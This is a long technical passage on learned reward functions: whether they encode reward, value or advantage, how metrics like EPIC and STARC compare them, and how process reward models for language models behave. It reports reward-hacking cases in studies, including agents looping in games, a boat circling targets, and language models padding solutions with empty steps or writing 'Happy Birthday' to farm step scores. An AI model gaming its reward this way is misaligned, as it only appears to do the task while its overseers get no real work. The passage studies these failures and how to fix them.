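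Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using a simulated object that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They moved the wall and trained new agents. Agents trained on a reward function learned from comparisons averaged a return of −5.57 in the original maze and −5.04 in the changed one, while agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 and −6.59. The learned reward passed, but its training data came from a program with access to the true reward, so the result doesn't show whether human expectations would have caused a failure.

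The same experiment shows why engineers shouldn't rely on watching an agent in its original environment. Gleave and colleagues also learned two reward functions from demonstrations, training an agent alongside each. Those agents did well, with returns of about −5. When they trained new agents from scratch on the finished reward functions in the same maze, returns fell to about −27 and −31. The reward functions seem to have been reasonable only for the steps the first agents took.

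An agent can also behave well despite a mistake in its reward function, as long as no situation exposes it. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent will correctly go to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least preferred option.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some kinds of data offer no protection against this. The earlier lottery ticket, which has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, is an example. One reward function gives 49 for buying a winning ticket and −1 for buying a losing one. Another gives −0.5 for buying any ticket. Both average −0.5 per ticket, so a rater who judges decisions would make the same choices under either. If the chance of winning rises to 1 in 10, the first function's average becomes 0.1 × 49 − 0.9 = 4, while the second's stays at −0.5. More generally, if rewards can depend on the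 state reached, data from such choices do not limit what an action's average reward could be once its odds have changed.

A reward model may fail in a new environment because the images are unlike any in its training data, and its scores may then be noise. If the errors follow the old values, for example if cells near the locked door still score highly, a better explanation is that the model's scores reflect expected consequences.

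### Looking for loops

In the invented corridor, a robot that walks from A to B and back makes no progress and loses 2 in true reward, but its learned scores total 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 for each round trip. Under exact advantages, the round trip would total −2, and no loop could total more than zero because no advantage is above zero. A loop that repeatedly gets a positive score without progress is therefore a warning that the score mixes the value of means with the value of ends.

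Before drawing that conclusion, engineers have to set the zero point of the scores. Comparisons of equally long segments don't determine it, and subtracting 4 from every score in the table would turn the gain of 6.5 into a loss of 1.5. Knox and colleagues found that if the best score in every state is zero, errors in learned advantages don't affect an agent that plans ahead. Otherwise, the harm depends on the largest total score the agent can collect in a loop.

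In small environments, engineers can search for such loops by calculation. In larger ones, they can train an agent and watch whether its learned score keeps rising while its true score does not. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used video games, so true scores were available for comparison. Marklund and colleagues describe how the trained agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder it had to climb on its way to a key. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept collecting learned reward without catching him.

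Marklund and colleagues think the learned function rewarded the top of the ladder because of what usually came next. They are more cautious about Private Eye, where the agent sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. This suggests the model gave credit for almost catching him, which is a different mistake. The ladder is limited evidence about raters. They may have liked seeing the agent get closer to the key, but the network could also have spread some of the credit for the key backwards, or learned to recognise an image that often appeared before a reward.

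### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Training an agent for every test is slow, and poor behaviour may be the fault of the training algorithm. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first converts each function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

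Here s is the state left, a the action and s′ the state reached. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, E is the average over those draws, and γ is the discount factor. This conversion removes potential-based shaping. Extra credit for arriving in a state raises the first term, but it also lowers the average score for leaving that state, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted functions over a chosen sample of steps:

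distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. It therefore doesn't change when a reward is shaped, multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. None of these changes affects the best behaviour in the endless tasks that the theory assumes.

This makes EPIC a poor test of whether a score represents reward or advantage. Each advantage in the corridor table equals the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current state, which is a shaped version of the reward. If engineers calculate the advantage this way for every conceivable step, its EPIC distance from the true reward is zero. EPIC can detect the mixed score in the last column because that score adds half the value of the next state and subtracts nothing for the current state.

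The measured distance between two reward functions also depends on the sample of steps. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited state, which it rewards more than the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on steps from an expert agent and 0.397 on steps from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, so the small distance was misleading.

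Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small worst-case loss, as they define it. Their family of measures, also called STARC, does provide this guarantee. Like EPIC, STARC removes shaping and scale, but it replaces the reward for each possible result of an action with the average over those results. Two reward functions then have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in the given environment.

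Because of the averaging, STARC also gives a distance of zero between the two reward functions for the lottery ticket, although one scores the win and the other scores the decision to buy. The distance is no longer zero if the odds change, so engineers have to calculate it separately for each environment.

EPIC doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works, but it relies on reward values for steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned model's values for such steps can be inaccurate because they lie outside its training data. It proposes DARD, a measure that uses information about which steps can occur. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats reward functions that differ only by shaping as equivalent. That is sensible for predicting behaviour, but it hides the difference between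 a reward and an advantage.

All these measures need something to compare a model with. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several models in different ways and placing more trust in a large group of similar ones. This could expose a fault in one training method, but not a false belief that all the raters shared, since every model would learn it.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) rewrote learned reward functions as simpler equivalent ones before displaying them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. If the rewriting allows shaping, though, it could make a learned advantage look like an ordinary reward. Engineers who want to know what the original scores represent should look at both the original and the simplified version.

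### Scores that follow an irrelevant cue

A reward model's score may represent neither intrinsic nor situational value. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give the example of a system that learns about driving from a person. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system learns to reward braking when the light is on. The light accompanies good braking but isn't the reason for it. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

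Michaud and colleagues looked for such mistakes by measuring which parts of an image most influenced the learned score, then editing the image to test their guess about what the network was doing. In one small grid, the true reward was 1 when the agent covered a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network appeared to use only the image after the move, so the researchers suspected that its score depended only on whether a goal block was visible.

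Researchers removed the block from an image without moving the agent onto it, and the network's score rose to nearly 1. When they added a second block and let the agent cover one of the two, the score was close to 0. The network had learned to treat a missing block as success, because in its training data the block disappeared only when the agent covered it.

In the game Seaquest, the player's score display influenced the network's output more than any other part of the image. The display changed at the same time as the reward, so the network only had to detect that change. In Breakout, the display changed one step later, and the network relied mainly on the ball. Hiding the display made the network's output much noisier in Seaquest but didn't change it in Breakout.

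Michaud and colleagues trained the networks on the true reward of each step, so nobody's expectations could have caused these errors. The errors also did less damage than the changed scores might suggest. With two blocks in the grid, agents trained on the faulty function did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With the display hidden in Seaquest, they averaged a return of 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. The best behaviour depends on which option scores highest, and a small change in scores can alter that even when a larger one would not. Editing images can therefore show what a score depends on, but engineers still have to test how an agent trained on it behaves.

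Engineers can separate a cue from situational value by changing one and leaving the other alone. If they disconnect the dashboard light and the score for sensible braking falls, the model was relying on the light. They can then leave the light connected and collect ratings of braking on an empty road, where braking prevents nothing. Raters who valued braking for its consequences should rate it lower there, and a model retrained on those ratings should score it lower too. Engineers can test chatbot reward models with similar edits to text.

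The test is harder when raters themselves treat the cue as a sign of what will happen. Suppose they give low ratings to clips in which a cooking robot's kitchen fills with smoke. They may expect a fire, or only dislike the burnt food that usually comes with the smoke. Removing the smoke from the image would raise the model's score in both cases, so engineers could instead tell raters that the smoke is harmless, collect new ratings of the same clips and retrain the model. If raters had expected a fire, the penalty for smoke should disappear. If the network had been using smoke to detect burnt food, the penalty should remain, because the two still appear together. Adding clips with smoke but no burnt food would correct the network's reliance on smoke, but it wouldn't stop raters from expecting a fire.

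## What the reward models of language models represent

A chatbot's reward model usually gives a single score to a whole reply, and the language model is trained to produce replies that score highly. Later turns in the conversation don't count toward that score, so the discount factor is effectively 0.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a reply can be seen as a long series of decisions. Knox and colleagues describe the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as giving every token a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the score for the whole reply. The total reward therefore equals that score, however long the reply is.

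Including expected consequences in the scores does little harm under this arrangement. Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out an important detail. The assistant can guess the detail, with a 0.5 chance of writing a program that works, or ask, which raises the chance to 0.9. A working program is worth 10 to the user, and having to answer a question is worth −1. Guessing therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. A rater who looks ahead gives these scores, and the assistant learns to ask. It would learn to guess if the rater scored the question only on its intrinsic value of −1.

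One-reply training therefore works better with situational ratings, because the algorithm doesn't add the consequences itself. The rater's forecast of those consequences has to be roughly right, since nothing later in training corrects it.

### When the conversation continues

Suppose developers train the assistant on whole conversations and add up the same scores. Asking the question and then writing the program earns 8 + 9 = 17. A second, pointless question also gets 8, because the rater still expects a program with a 0.9 chance of working. The second question raises the total to 25 but lowers the conversation's value to the user from 8 to 7.

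Developers avoid this problem by ignoring later replies, but Knox and colleagues point out that developers don't justify this. If the scores are rewards, they should add up over a conversation. The comparisons can't justify the choice of discount factor either, because when each segment is a single reply, the discount factor doesn't affect the function that developers fit. It does often affect which behaviour is best.

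Knox and colleagues propose that a reward model's scores are advantages, which is what the standard method learns if raters judge by regret. The best reply to every prompt then scores 0, so the best possible total from any later point in the conversation is also 0. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring reply therefore behaves as well as possible over the whole conversation, whatever the weight given to future scores. Developers can keep the same code and drop the assumption that nothing follows the reply.

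In the example, asking the first question has an advantage of 0 and guessing has −3. Once the user has answered, writing the program has an advantage of 0 and asking a pointless question has −1. An assistant that added up these scores would have no reason to keep asking.

This interpretation offers a rationale for a method that works, but it isn't evidence that people who compare chatbot replies judge by regret. The human choices that favoured the regret model came from a delivery game. Comparing replies to the same prompt can't show whether people judge chatbot replies by regret, because only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. Scores of 8 and 5 fit the choices exactly as well as 0 and −3.

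Adding a constant to every score is harmless when the assistant is trained on single replies, but not when developers add up scores over a conversation. If every score is 5 too high, the pointless question earns 4 instead of −1, so the assistant again has a reason to ask it.

Knox and colleagues mention two reasons developers might still want a true reward function for conversations. Such a function might generalise better when users respond differently from before, and it would let a language model learn from the long-term results of its replies.

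### Scoring each step of a solution

In tasks with many steps, the problem can arise within a single reply. A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning, so it can show where a solution went wrong. People can supply the training data by marking each step correct or incorrect, but this is slow and expensive.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the marking of solution steps for mathematics problems with known answers. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they have a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. The "soft" label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, so five successes give 0.625. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

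If a correct answer is worth 1 and everything else 0, the soft label estimates the value function, assuming the completer finishes the solution. The step itself is worth 0 unless it gives the correct answer. The label also depends on the completer, because a weak model may be unable to carry out a good idea.

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels, which were easier to use with standard software. Its scores therefore estimate the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. That chance is about 0.57 (1 − 0.9⁸) if each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, and above 0.99 if each has a 0.5 chance. A step that contributes nothing can score very well as long as the problem is still solvable.

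The step scores helped both in choosing among finished solutions, where Wang and colleagues judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and in reinforcement learning. Training Mistral-7B with step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. Training with a reward model that scored only complete solutions reached 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

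### Adding up the step scores

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which causes trouble when each reward is already an estimate of future success. Suppose a language model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. Its first step raises the chance to 0.5, its second raises it to 0.6, and its third leaves it there. If the model then adds an empty step, such as "Let us continue," its total reward rises by another 0.6 even though its chance of success has not changed.

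| Step | Score | Sum of scores so far | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Empty extra step | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0 |

The empty step raises the sum of the scores from 1.7 to 2.3, although it doesn't make the solution more likely to succeed. Ten such steps would add 6. The changes in score, by contrast, add up to 0.2 with or without the empty steps.

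Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this failure in practice. They labelled steps as Wang and colleagues did, with hard labels from eight attempts. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward for correct final answers plus different versions of the learned scores.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
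|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and a score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Training on the raw step scores reduced the model's accuracy to 11.16% early on, less than half its original level, and performance then got even worse. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. It continued with steps that had almost no content, and even "nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's total was 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer was only 5.

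Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.6, the steps in the earlier example receive rewards of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0, so padding with extra steps no longer increases the total reward.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The three original steps then get −0.1, 0.6 and 0, for a total of 0.5. With the empty step, they get −0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0, still for a total of 0.5. Starting from any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's score. The algorithm therefore counts the expected success once instead of again at every later step.

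Training with both repairs beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point, so for this model the repairs mainly prevented the damage. Wang and colleagues had added step scores without any such repair and still improved their models. One possible reason is that they limited sequences to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of success, as in the last column of the example. A step that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.5 earns 0.1, and a step that lowers it earns a negative reward. This is an advantage measured against what the model would achieve on average, not against the best possible step. The paper adds it to the usual reward for a correct answer.

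The chance of success is measured with a separate model, called the prover. If the model in training were its own prover, the scores would add nothing, because the standard algorithm already calculates its advantages from the final answers. A prover that is too weak fails after every step and one that is too strong always succeeds, so their success rates don't distinguish helpful steps from useless ones.

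One way to strengthen a prover is to give it several attempts and count it as successful if any of them works. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after a different step, a gap of 20 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances of success rise to about 34% and 76%, and the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 attempts, they rise to about 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In Setlur and colleagues' tests of searching for solutions, four attempts worked best for most models.

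In reinforcement learning with two sizes of Google's Gemma model, rewarding progress rather than only final answers raised accuracy by more than 7% and made training five to six times more data-efficient. The smaller model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models it was helping to train soon surpassed it.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The trained model began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", which earned a positive reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. In one case, the model then wrote that it only had to plug in the values, and gave −2 when the correct answer was −12. The same thing happened in several training runs.

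This is some of the clearest evidence that the difference between value and advantage matters in language models, because only the type of step score changed. In theory, the two rewards produce the same updates if the algorithm can compare every possible next step from the same point, since the subtracted amount is the same for all of them. In practice, it compares only a few, and a high score for a trivial step can cause bad updates.

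A progress score still doesn't measure intrinsic value, since the same step can score 0.3 with one prover and 0 with another. Setlur and colleagues don't want the scores to measure even whether a step is mathematically correct, because a model may need trivial or incorrect steps to find the answer.

### Taking the lowest score

A process reward model doesn't have to estimate future success. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K, a data set of human judgments about whether each reasoning step was correct. When they used the sum of its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, performance still collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

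Cheng and colleagues found that steps in which the model prepared to solve the problem scored higher than steps in which it tried to solve it and made mistakes. The model learned to prepare and never solve anything. The researchers therefore scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. In the earlier example, the lowest score is 0.5 with or without the empty step.

With the minimum, average accuracy reached 49.3% without known answers. Training on known answers alone reached 48.3% and took about three times as long to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The best result, 53.3%, came from using step scores throughout and adding known answers for a tenth of the problems.

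Using the minimum also has a weakness, because a reply with no real content has no bad steps. After about 270 training steps without known answers, the language model's step-based reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. It had learned to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its scores for these phrases could not take into account that no solution followed. Including some known answers prevented this in Cheng and colleagues' main experiment.

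These results also show that padding alone doesn't prove that a score measures expected success, because scores for correctness can cause padding too if they are positive and the algorithm adds them up. A better test would be to add a correct but irrelevant calculation, such as 7 × 8 = 56, to a solution that already contains a fatal error. A model that scores correctness should give the new step a high score, while a model that estimates the chance of success should give it a low one because the solution is still likely to fail.

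A score that perfectly measures whether a step is correct does not necessarily measure the step's intrinsic value. An extra correct calculation is of no use to someone who only wants the answer, but a teacher who wants to see sound reasoning might value each correct step.

Later surveys describe the same failures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics often add correct but unnecessary steps, or write very few, without getting more answers right. It also lists newer fixes, including one for code generation that rewards good reasoning only if the program works. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition and reasoning without solving the problem as common failures. Because it is a survey of earlier experiments, it is weak evidence of how often the newest models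 fail in these ways.

### How much of a score depends on the prompt

Reward models for chatbots score a reply together with its prompt, but Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training often neglects the prompt. Training only has to widen the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, and the model can sometimes do this using features of the replies alone. Its scores may then be wrong when the same replies appear with a different prompt.

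Mao and colleagues split each score into a part that depends only on the reply and a part that also depends on the prompt. Their method uses information theory, but a simpler calculation illustrates it. Suppose a long, polite reply scores 2 with its own prompt and 1.8 on average with unrelated prompts. Then only 0.2 of the score comes from how well the reply answers its prompt.

The part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt may reflect instrumental value. For example, politeness may score well everywhere because raters expect it to keep users calm. Intrinsic value can also vary with the prompt. A user who asks for a poem about autumn may enjoy the poem for its own sake, although it would be a terrible reply to a question about tax. Splitting the reward this way can show that a reward model is neglecting context, but not why raters liked a reply.

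*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) presents a related method, which trains a separate network, called a prompt decoder, to help train the reward model. One test uses 300 pairs of replies on helpfulness, mathematics and safety, plus versions of the preferred replies that another language model rewrote to change their style. This addresses reliance on style, which is a different problem from mistaking means for ends.

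### One-word answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives ten openly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examines which single-token replies they score highest and lowest. The rankings differ greatly, even between models from the same developer.

The score for a one-word answer measures how good the word is as a reply. That may differ from the intrinsic value of what the word names, even though the question asks directly about worth and the answer involves no plan. If "health" scores highly, the reward model might be tracking the value of health itself, the value of everything health makes possible, or how often people give that answer. Single words are also unusual replies for a chatbot, so the scores may be unreliable for the same reason scores for strange images are.

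If the raters behind these models shared one ranking of what matters most, at most one of the models' conflicting rankings could match it. Engineers therefore shouldn't treat any one model's ranking as a measure of human values. The differences could come from the ratings, the training method or the language models underlying the reward models, and the rankings alone don't show which.

### The preferences of language models themselves

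Researchers can also study a language model's preferences separately from its reward model's scores. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents language models with choices between outcomes in many scenarios and checks how well the choices fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model prefers it. The fit is better for more capable models.

The paper also tests for instrumentality, whether a model values some outcomes because they lead to others. For example, suppose a language model gives a promotion a utility of 10 and no promotion a utility of 0, and taking a course raises the chance of promotion from 0.2 to 0.5. If the model values the course only as a means to promotion, taking it should have a utility 3 higher than not taking it.

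A difference of 3 fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that assigns value to learning for its own sake and none to promotions. As in the placebo test, researchers could distinguish between these explanations by stating in the input that the course no longer affects promotions and checking whether the model's preference for the course disappears.

Even a clear result would not show what a reward model represents, because a language model can pick up preferences from the text it first learned from, and later training may change them only partly. Researchers could adapt the test by using a reward model to score a reply that recommends the course, once with a prompt in which the course improves the chance of promotion and once with a prompt in which it doesn't. A lower score in the second case would suggest that the score reflects the stated consequences. If the score stayed the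 same, the reward model might be scoring the course as an end in itself, or its scores might just be insensitive to the prompt, as Mao and colleagues found.

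## What happens when expected consequences are optimised as reward

A reward model that gives credit for taking a course because it may lead to a promotion includes an expected consequence in the reward. This can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the model adds the credit. If it adds the change in the value of expected consequences at each step, the best behaviour stays the same, but if it adds their full value each time, an agent can collect the same credit repeatedly.

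### Paying for changes in value

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when engineers can safely add extra rewards to guide an agent. Their method is the potential-based shaping from the section on testing, with Φ(s), the potential, as the number for state s:

shaped reward = reward + Φ(state reached) − Φ(state left)

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The additions come to

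[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so if every ending has a potential of 0, the additions total −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this total is the same for every policy and the best policy is still the best. With a discount factor γ, the same argument works if the addition is γΦ(state reached) − Φ(state left).

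Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of change to the rewards, except rescaling, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. More changes may be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes the full set.

When an agent returns to the state it started from, the changes in potential add up to zero. In the earlier corridor, cell A had a value of 9 and cell B a value of 8. Walking from A to B and back changes the value by −1 and then by +1, for a total of 0. If the reward is instead the value of each cell the agent enters, the round trip gives 8 + 9 = 17, and each further trip adds another 17.

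Engineers made this kind of mistake in hand-written rewards long before they learned rewards from ratings. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles. Suppose such an agent receives 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for each metre it moves away. It then gets 10 every time it rides a circle that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back. Subtracting 1 for each metre it moves away would bring the total back to 0. Potential-based shaping does this if the potential is minus the distance to the goal.

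Marklund and colleagues also mention a boat-racing agent that Amodei and Clark described in 2016. Its designers wanted it to finish laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap.

### Using an advantage as the reward

An exact advantage is a safe way to include expected consequences in a reward. As with the chatbot replies in the previous section, the best action in every state scores 0, so the best possible future is worth 0 from every state. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that looks ahead therefore never has a reason to prefer an action with a lower immediate score.

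An exact advantage, which is the true reward shaped by the value function, also makes learning easier. Knox and colleagues compared agents on 100 random grid tasks using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. The agents learned fastest when the reward was the exact advantage and slowest when it was the true reward. Agents rewarded with advantages estimated from 100,000 artificial choices fell in between.

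Estimated advantages can fail as a reward because their zero point may be wrong. In the earlier grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If all the fitted scores are 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping forward and back then adds 1 per round trip, so an agent that maximises its undiscounted total score will never finish. If the scores are 1 too low, every step scores −1 or lower, and the agent ends the task as soon as it can. That does no harm here, but it would in a task that the agent should keep doing, such as patrolling a building.

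Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In each run, they compared an agent that planned ahead using the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could tell which agent would do better from two facts: whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total, and whether the right behaviour was to end the task.

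Their fix, mentioned earlier, is to continue segments past the end of the task with extra steps worth 0. In 30 random grids, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0. More data moved it closer still, but it never reached 0. Without the extra steps, agents that used the scores as rewards did poorly.

A cruder fix is to subtract the best score in each state from every score in that state. This removed every difference between the two agents in the 90 small grids, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because the raters may have been judging partial returns. Suppose every action in a swamp has a reward of -5. If the model has learned these rewards correctly, the subtraction turns them all into 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to stay out of the swamp.

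Mistakenly treating an advantage as a reward did limited damage on average in these experiments. However, Knox and colleagues warn that even after their fix, the learned scores often bias an agent too strongly towards or against finishing.

### An example with three states

An advantage subtracts the value of the state that the agent leaves. Marklund and colleagues (AAAI 2026) study learned rewards that lack this subtraction and so reward the agent for the level of value. In their main example, conflating value with reward to even a very small degree causes serious harm.

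The example is an endless task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of -1, and from the intermediate state it can move to a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it always returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely. The paper leaves the goal reward and the probability of leaving the common state as variables. Here the goal reward is 20, and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01.

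The best policy is to move whenever possible. An agent that does this spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps, or 0.186 per step. The worst policy is to go to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Totals have no limit in an endless task, so Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the amount by which the agent's future rewards exceed the best long-run average. Only differences in value matter, so the common state can have a value of 0. The other two follow:

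- goal: 20 − 0.186 + 0 = 19.814
- intermediate state: −1 − 0.186 + 19.814 = 18.627 (before rounding)

The intermediate state is therefore nearly as valuable as the goal, even though being there is unpleasant.

The degree of conflation, β, is again the weight on value in the learned score, with 1 − β on reward. Leaving aside changes of scale and added constants, which make no difference to the best behaviour in an endless task, the scores are

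- common state: 0
- intermediate state: −(1 − β) + 18.627β = −1 + 19.627β
- goal: 20(1 − β) + 19.814β = 20 − 0.186β

An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects that state's score at every step. An agent that keeps moving collects the last two scores once every 102 steps, for an average of

(19 + 19.441β) / 102 = 0.186 + 0.191β

Staying becomes the better choice when −1 + 19.627β is greater than 0.186 + 0.191β, which means β is above 1.186 / 19.437, or about 0.061.

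| Degree of conflation | Learned score per step if the agent keeps moving | Learned score per step if it stays in the intermediate state | True reward per step under the policy it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 5% | 0.196 | −0.019 | 0.186 |
| 7% | 0.200 | 0.374 | −1 |
| 100% | 0.377 | 18.627 | −1 |

There is no gradual decline. At 5% the mistake costs nothing, and at 7% the agent behaves as badly as it possibly can.

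According to the general theorem, for any degree of conflation, however small, an agent trained on the learned function will earn −1 per step if the reward at the goal is large enough and the agent leaves the common state rarely enough. The bounds in Marklund and colleagues' proof are very conservative. For a conflation of 6%, they require a reward above 2,500, although the calculation above shows that 20 is almost enough.

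The failure occurs because the learned function rewards the agent for a state's value. If the function added only the change in value, staying in the intermediate state would add 0 to that state's reward of −1, and the agent would have no reason to stay.

### How ratings produce the mistake

The standard method can produce complete conflation, rather than 7%, even when engineers make sensible choices. If a rater judges by bootstrapped return and compares single steps from the same state, the fitted function is her value function plus a constant. The reward for the starting state is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it cancels, leaving only the difference in value between the two states reached. Under the partial-return model, that difference can only be a difference in reward.

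In the three-state example, suppose a rater compares moving on from the intermediate state with staying there. The values differ by about 1.19, so she prefers moving on about 77% of the time. The values of reaching the intermediate state and remaining in the common state differ by 18.627, so she almost always prefers reaching it. The scores that reproduce both patterns are 0, 18.627 and 19.814.

These scores rank the goal above the intermediate state, as the rater does. Yet the trained agent stays in the intermediate state, because it earns 18.627 there at every step, while moving on earns 19.814 once and then nothing for 100 steps on average. The agent does the opposite of what the rater recommended, even though the reward model predicts her choices perfectly.

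With complete conflation, the agent can fail even when the reward at the goal is small. Marklund and colleagues prove that any reward above about 1.01 is enough to cause failure when the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01. A reward of 1 or less wouldn't be worth pursuing, so the agent fails in nearly every version of the task that is worth doing. They also expect severe misalignment with longer segments, which give a mixture of reward and value instead of the pure value function.

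Ho and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2015. According to Marklund and colleagues, the 2015 study found that people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one, and that treating this feedback as immediate reward could keep an agent in unrewarding states.

### Which tasks are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues think two features of the environment make an agent sensitive to conflation. High-reward states are hard to visit often, and some states that the agent can visit often have high value but a reward well below average.

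The table repeats the calculation for other chances of leaving the common state, with the goal reward fixed at 20, to show how much the first feature matters.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Best average reward | Conflation needed for the agent to get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 17% |
| 1 | 6.33 | It never gets stuck |

If the agent can always leave at once, it reaches the goal every third step, and even a function that consists entirely of value leads it there. At the other extreme, with a reward of 200 and a chance of 0.001, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

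The other feature determines whether the agent can get stuck and how much reward it loses if it does. An agent that can't stay in the intermediate state or return to it directly can't collect the misplaced credit repeatedly. If the intermediate state had a reward of 0.15 instead of −1, an agent that stayed there would lose only about 0.05 per step compared with the best policy.

Some real tasks have both features. The agent at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge could collect credit there indefinitely but could finish the level only once. Similarly, a language model can write any number of promising steps but gives only one final answer.

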